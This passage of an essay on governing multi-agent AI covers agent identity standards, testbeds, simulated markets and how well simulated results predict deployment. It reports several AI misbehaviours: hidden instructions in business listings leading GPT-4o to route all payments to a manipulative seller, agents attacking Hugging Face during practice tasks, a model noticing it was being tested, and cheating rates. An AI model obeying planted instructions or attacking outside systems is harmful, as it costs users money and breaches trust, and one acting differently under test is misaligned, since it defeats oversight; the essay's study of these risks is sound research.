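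That is hard to settle when no single organisation is in charge, and Reid and colleagues add that even the identity standards that shared controls would depend on are incomplete. Tech Policy Press' *A Wakeup Call for Governance of Multiagent AI Interactions* suggests learning from shipping, where vessels broadcast their position and ownership data. The comparison is helpful for accountability but makes the task look too easy, because ships are large, expensive and impossible to copy, while anyone with a suitable computer can run an unregistered agent.

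### Is there a reason to hurry?

The main argument for acting now is that early standards become hard to replace. Suppose 100 companies use the same protocol, and each gains 1 from every other company its agents can reach. A safer protocol would be worth an extra 20 to each company, but agents using different protocols can't communicate. If all 100 companies switched, each would get 99 + 20 = 119 instead of 99. A company that switched alone would get only 20. Switching becomes worthwhile only after 40 others have done it, so no company has a reason to go first. With only ten companies, the first to switch would get 20 instead of 9.

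The argument for hurrying applies much less to tools that work without wide adoption. Chan and colleagues note that an agent ID is useful only if others recognise it, while rollbacks and systems for reviewing an agent's actions help even if few adopt them. A safer protocol that is compatible with the old one also avoids most of the difficulty of switching. The urgent work is therefore on identities and message formats, where incompatible standards cause the most trouble.

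Setting an identity standard early also settles how much privacy people give up. If every action can be traced to a name, people may be less willing to expose wrongdoing, and criminals could use a leaked log to find agents worth attacking. But tracing an agent doesn't require a universal register. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a method in which investigators place a distinctive marker in material that a suspicious agent will read, and the agent's provider then searches its records for the marker. In tests, simple text markers worked almost perfectly when nobody was trying to evade them, and markers based on meaning survived paraphrasing. The method depends on the provider's cooperation, so it can't trace an agent that someone runs on their own computer, but it would cover many ordinary cases with much less surveillance than a register would involve.

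Certificates can also create false confidence. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices, often carried out no checks. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one, presumably because the worst sites had the most to gain from being certified. Certificates for agents could mislead people too, particularly if they make untestable promises, such as that an agent will never break a rule. Narrow claims that outsiders can check, such as which tools an agent can use, are much safer to standardise early.

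Whoever controls the identity system could also shut out competitors by refusing to recognise their agents' IDs or records. A restaurant can't move its Yelp reviews to Google, and an agent might lose its reputation in the same way by changing platforms. This is a serious problem for a market with a single official directory, like the one Tomašev and colleagues propose. Portable records would help, but a dominant company has little reason to offer them.

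The strongest objection to spending charitable money here is that industry may set good standards by itself. In December 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that it was founding the Agentic AI Foundation with Anthropic and Block, a payments company, with support from Google, Microsoft and others. The foundation is part of the Linux Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects. Anthropic gave it the Model Context Protocol, a widely used way of connecting agents to tools and data. Rivals have already agreed, then, to share some important standards. But Willison (2025) reports in *Agentic AI Foundation* that its eight founding "platinum" members joined at a level costing $350,000. Small businesses and people whom agents might harm are unlikely to have the same influence.

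Industry will probably provide whatever helps agents close deals. Companies already sell escrow, in which a third party holds the money until both sides have done their part. Chan and colleagues expect more resistance to incident reports and to rollbacks, because a shop can't plan its stock if customers' agents keep undoing orders. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes infrastructure for detecting and remedying harm as less mature.

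Researchers could test part of this directly with a small grant. They could revoke a misbehaving agent's identity on one company's platform, then measure how long its copies can keep trading on other companies' platforms.

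## Test environments and whether their results hold in the world

Researchers need testbeds to find out which remedy stops thousands of agents from fixing prices or spreading malicious instructions, because nobody should run that experiment on real customers. A researcher can still revoke one agent's identity on a live platform without doing much harm.

The Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners see testbeds as the first bottleneck because other research is hard to compare without them. By late 2026, though, researchers had plenty of testbeds but much less evidence of external validity, the degree to which a testbed's results hold in real deployment.

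### Five requirements that conflict

The 2026 joint call asks for testbeds with five qualities:

- Scale: a realistic number of agents, with a suitable variety of tools and knowledge.
- Fidelity: agents that behave like the leading models, not like crude stand-ins.
- External validity: a reasoned account of the real conditions under which the results should and shouldn't hold.
- Safety: a way to study dangerous group behaviour without letting it out.
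- Reproducibility: other teams can repeat a test and compare methods.

Scale and fidelity conflict most directly, because better models cost more to run. If 1,000 agents each call a leading model 1,000 times at one cent a call, one run costs $10,000. At that rate, 300 runs cost $3 million, as much as three of the funding call's largest grants.

The call suggests using distilled models, which are small models trained to imitate a larger one. At a twentieth of the price, the 300 runs would cost $150,000. But a distilled model mainly learns what the larger one usually does, and the behaviour that matters for safety may be rare. The distilled model also has to react to other agents as the original would, and Vaid's experiments on copied cheating suggest that two models that match when tested alone may still differ in a group. A team could check this by replacing some of the small models with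 the original and seeing whether the group's behaviour changes.

Realism also conflicts with safety. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while working on practice exercises, and more realistic tools give agents more ways to attack real systems. Cutting off all outside access is safer, but agents may then notice that they are in a test, as Claude Fable 5.2 did in its simulated vending business.

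Realism also makes experiments harder to repeat. Live websites change and companies withdraw old models, so a team may be unable to rerun its own study a year later. Open-weight models avoid the second problem because anyone can download and keep them, but they are less capable than the best models.

### Repeated games

The simplest environments are games with two players and two moves. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had five models play 1,224 such games, each lasting ten rounds. In a Prisoner's Dilemma against a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine, GPT-4 never cooperated again after the first round.

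The game is so simple that Akata and colleagues could test one explanation at a time. GPT-4 stayed unforgiving when they renamed the moves, reordered them, lengthened the game or added a cover story. It began to cooperate again when they told it that other players sometimes make mistakes. Its unforgiving play wasn't clearly an error, since in theory players should defect throughout when both know which round is the last.

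In a second game, the players want to attend the same event but prefer different ones. GPT-4 got 10 points if both chose its favourite, 7 if both chose the other event, and nothing if they chose different events. Its partner alternated between the two. GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite, so they met in only half the rounds, and it earned about 50 points over ten rounds. It would have earned 85 if it had matched its partner's choices.

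GPT-4 might have failed to adapt to its partner because it didn't notice the pattern in the partner's moves, or because it noticed the pattern but didn't use it. When Akata and colleagues asked it to predict those moves, it did so correctly from the fifth round on but still didn't adapt. It coordinated better when it had to predict its partner's move before choosing its own. GPT-4 is now an old model, so we can learn little about current agents from its scores, but few experiments in larger environments have separated two explanations so clearly.

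### Simulated societies and a live one

Simulated societies have grown quickly. A well-known 2023 simulation had 25 agents in a small town, a later one had 10,000, and OASIS, a simulated social network that *EconSimulacra* (2026) cites, has a million. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue that no existing system is a full society of agents. For that, agents would need their own goals, shared rules, freedom to decide how to act, and lasting contact in large numbers. In the 10,000-agent simulation, for example, the agents had cooperative goals and operated under rules that their designers had fixed.

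Lee and colleagues also warn that causes become harder to identify as a simulation gets more complex. A large simulated society can show that opinions may polarise, but researchers may not be able to tell why if its agents differ in memory, friends and information.

Careful record-keeping helps researchers trace what happens in a test environment. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (2026), 100 agents run an economy for 26 simulated weeks while the software logs every transaction. Money can't appear or vanish, so researchers can calculate exactly where a business's profit margin went. The paper also describes Agentopia, which follows 100 agents for ten simulated years, but in coarse steps and without measuring the economy as a whole.

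Since January 2026, researchers have also been able to observe Moltbook, a live social network whose members are all AI agents. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) covers 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from Moltbook's first 40 days. The agents in the simulated town had organised parties and formed relationships, but on Moltbook 91.4% of authors never returned to a discussion they had started, and only 3.3% of interactions were mutual, compared with 22–60% on human platforms.

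The two sets of agents had very different instructions. The town's designers gave its agents goals, memories and acquaintances. A Moltbook agent keeps no memory between sessions, and every 30 minutes it downloads a checklist from the platform and carries it out. Agents ignored the platform's advice to upvote good posts until it became a step in the checklist.

Moltbook is weak evidence about what agents do when left to themselves. Lee and colleagues point out that the public record doesn't show which posts users requested and which the agents made without being asked. The agents also had little at stake, so their indifference to one another doesn't show how agents would behave if they had money to lose.

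### A simulated market

Markets are useful test environments because agents have something at stake and researchers can measure the results. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source market built mainly at Microsoft. Up to 100 customers' agents look for a restaurant or a building contractor among up to 300 businesses, each with its own agent. The agents can search, send messages, propose an order, pay and check for replies.

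The score for each purchase is

customer's gain = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. Value is twice the average price of the items the customer wants. If a dish costs $11 on average, its value is $22, and a customer who pays $10 for it gains $12. If the customer also needs outdoor seating and the restaurant has none, the customer loses $10.

When the market gave each customer's agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total gain for customers. Gains were lower with an ordinary search, and fell further as the search returned more businesses. Going from three results to 100 reduced the total gain by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw.

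The agents also tended to accept whichever offer arrived first. They chose the first of three proposals 60–100% of the time, usually 10 to 30 times as often as the third. The bias was weakest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, but it still chose the first proposal 4.5 times as often as the third (60% versus 13.3%). If real shopping agents behaved this way, a business would gain more from answering quickly than from cutting its prices.

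Bansal and colleagues also planted manipulative businesses in the market. Some used fake awards and invented reviews, and others hid instructions in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these manipulations, but hidden instructions often led GPT-4o to send every payment to the manipulative business.

This kind of market is good for testing a single design choice, such as how many search results to show, while everything else stays the same. It is less useful for studying reputations or cartels, because the agents don't learn from earlier purchases. The customers, menus and prices are also synthetic, and Bansal and colleagues suspect that the harm from extra search results may come partly from their own design.

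Newer markets aren't necessarily larger than Magentic Marketplace. *Market-Bench* (2026) has 20 agents and six time steps. The town economy has fewer agents than Magentic Marketplace but runs much longer, and duration matters more than the number of agents for anything that depends on trust.

### Comparing simulations with real behaviour

Roboticists have long studied why machines that work in simulation fail outside it, and *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) argues that AI researchers are needlessly starting from scratch. A few studies have now compared how language models perform in simulation and outside it.

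The largest study comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a newer model write the next reply. They used the share of bad replies to predict how often that model would misbehave after release, then checked the predictions against real use. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations in total.

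Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. When the rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for tests made from deliberately difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, the method did no better than a forecast that rates would stay the same. The correlation can be high despite this because common kinds of misbehaviour tend to stay common and rare ones rare.

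The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. The method predicted one form of cheating in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software. With a perfect copy of the software, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

This method doesn't transfer easily to groups of agents because it keeps the earlier conversation fixed and replaces only one reply. In a negotiation, a different first offer would change the other agent's answer and then everything after it, so the original transcript would soon stop showing what the agents would do.

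Simulating the people an agent deals with introduces its own errors. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) compared simulated shoppers with real people and found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the shopper. The simulations understated agents' performance on hard tasks and overstated it on moderately hard ones. Simulations may be better at ranking agents than at estimating their exact success rates. In *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), a company compared several versions of its customer-service agent in simulated and real conversations, and its simulator came closer to the real ranking than a simpler one did.

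A simulation can also get the overall result right for the wrong reasons. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) warns that a model of human cooperation may reproduce the group's overall behaviour and still be inadequate for explaining it or predicting what an intervention would do. Safety researchers usually want to intervene, so they need more than a match in overall behaviour.

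None of these studies compares a simulated market of agents with a real one. Anthropic's Project Deal, in which agents traded employees' belongings, offers a small hint that the bias towards first offers may not be universal. An Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and let several interested buyers bid it up to $65. This doesn't refute the earlier finding, because the agent was selling rather than buying and was a newer model than most of those in Magentic Marketplace.

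### How many runs, and how many worlds

Suppose a team runs a simulated market 300 times and never sees a cartel. If cartels formed in 1% of runs, the chance of seeing none in 300 independent runs would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So by the usual 95% standard, 300 runs without a cartel can't rule out a failure rate just under 1%. If that rate held in the real world, a million interactions could produce nearly 10,000 failures.

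As a rule of thumb, if a test produces no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 divided by the number of runs. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would therefore take 3 million runs without a failure. Bansal and colleagues ran each experiment five times, which is enough to reveal a tenfold bias, but something that never happens in five runs could still happen 45% of the time.

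Sample size should be measured in runs rather than agents, because agents in the same run see the same prices, read the same messages and copy one another. When Moltbook changed its checklist in March 2026, the number of daily posts halved. Over 120,000 agents had posted there, but their response to the change counts as one observation.

Kohli's formula for effective votes also works here, with agents in place of judges. The table uses it to show how many independent observations 1,000 agents are equivalent to when researchers divide them among worlds in different ways. Here, ρ is the correlation between the results of agents in the same world.

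| Arrangement | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One world of 1,000 agents | 10 | 2 |
| 10 worlds of 100 agents | 92 | 20 |
| 100 worlds of 10 agents | 526 | 182 |

Small worlds provide more information for the same money, but only about how small worlds behave. If a cartel becomes likely only when hundreds of agents can talk to one another, running 100 worlds of ten agents will not show this. The team then has to run many copies of the large world and gives up the savings from using small ones.

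When researchers compare two rules for a whole market, each market counts as only one observation. Anthropic ran two Project Deal markets with only the stronger model and two with a mixture, to reduce the risk of mistaking chance for a real difference. Its analysis also accounted for the dependence between deals made by the same person. Two markets of each kind are still very few, but randomly assigning models to people made the comparison within the mixed markets much stronger.

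The harm done by a given failure rate also depends on whether agents fail independently. Independent failures at a 1% rate occur steadily, and people can learn to handle them. But if all the agents react to the same trigger, nothing may go wrong for months and then most of them may fail at about the same time. An average rate from a testbed doesn't distinguish the two cases, so researchers should also report how failures cluster.

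### The dispute over toy models

The 2026 call largely excludes toy systems such as repeated games, and critics of such games have good evidence. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) argues that these games leave out the feedback and enforcement of real marketplaces. Results also change with details that game theory treats as irrelevant. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) cites a study in which the wording of a game affected results as much as the choice of model did. *Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o tended to cooperate more in French than in Arabic or Mandarin.

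*The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that longer recall makes agents less inclined to cooperate, so a game that gives an agent ten rounds of history may not show how an agent with months of records would behave. Researchers also cannot assume that a result will hold for the next model, because *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that cooperation differs between models from different developers and between model generations.

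But simple games also let researchers discover such effects. They can change the language, keep everything else fixed and rerun a two-move game a thousand times for very little money. In a society of 10,000 agents, they could easily miss the same effect among many others. Theory can also supply exact predictions to test in simple games, such as the point at which a self-interested country should stop gambling on war.

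A richer environment isn't automatically more realistic. The simulated town was far more elaborate than a repeated game, but it would have been a poor predictor of behaviour on Moltbook. A test that gave a single agent Moltbook's checklist and a page of posts would probably have predicted the platform's empty conversations better. A test has to include whatever drives the agents' behaviour in deployment, which may be quite simple.

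The funders are right not to treat a result from a toy game as a forecast, but they should still accept it as the first step of a project. To follow up on GPT-4's refusal to forgive, for example, a team could first check whether current models still do this in the simple game. It could then simulate a market in which a supplier's agent misses one delivery but makes all later ones on time, and add memory, free conversation and rival suppliers one at a time. If the refusal disappeared at some step, the team would know which feature to study. Finally, it could look for the same pattern in the records of a real purchasing agent.

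### What researchers can do now

Shared logging is the easiest improvement. If every testbed recorded the same facts in the same format (which model each agent ran on, whom it acted for, what it saw, what it did and when), one team's detector could run on another team's data. The software isn't difficult to write, and although getting rival groups to adopt one format is harder, a funder can make it a condition of a grant.

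Common scenarios would also require few resources. Several teams could run the same purchase in their own environments, with the same models and instructions. A bias towards the first offer would probably come from the agents if it appeared in every environment, and from the market's design if it appeared only in Magentic Marketplace. Until such comparisons exist, it is sensible to limit claims to general patterns and avoid exact figures, as *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) does for its simulation, in which language models play strategic roles.

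Data from real deployments would help most, but are harder to get. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) lists several public collections of Moltbook data, which are useful for studying how agents follow a platform's instructions. Records of agents trading on behalf of different people are mostly private. OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't see real conversations with its models. When Williams and colleagues used a public collection of chats instead, their predictions were weaker but still informative. There is no comparable public collection of deals between agents.

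A university could run a small market like Anthropic's Project Deal with people who agree to publish their agents' messages. Anthropic gave Project Deal's participants budgets that totaled $6,900. Before the university's market opened, several teams could use their testbeds to predict the prices, the number of deals and how often agents accepted the first offer. Each market would give only one observation of the market as a whole, so the university would have to repeat it, but even ten markets would cost less than many academic experiments.

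Tests will still be unable to rule out very rare failures, since a million runs without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of three in a million. They also won't give precise forecasts about agents that nobody has built yet. Researchers have no real cases to compare with a simulation of two powerful AI systems on the brink of war. For that problem, simple models with explicit assumptions may be the best evidence available, which is a good reason for some funder to keep paying for them.
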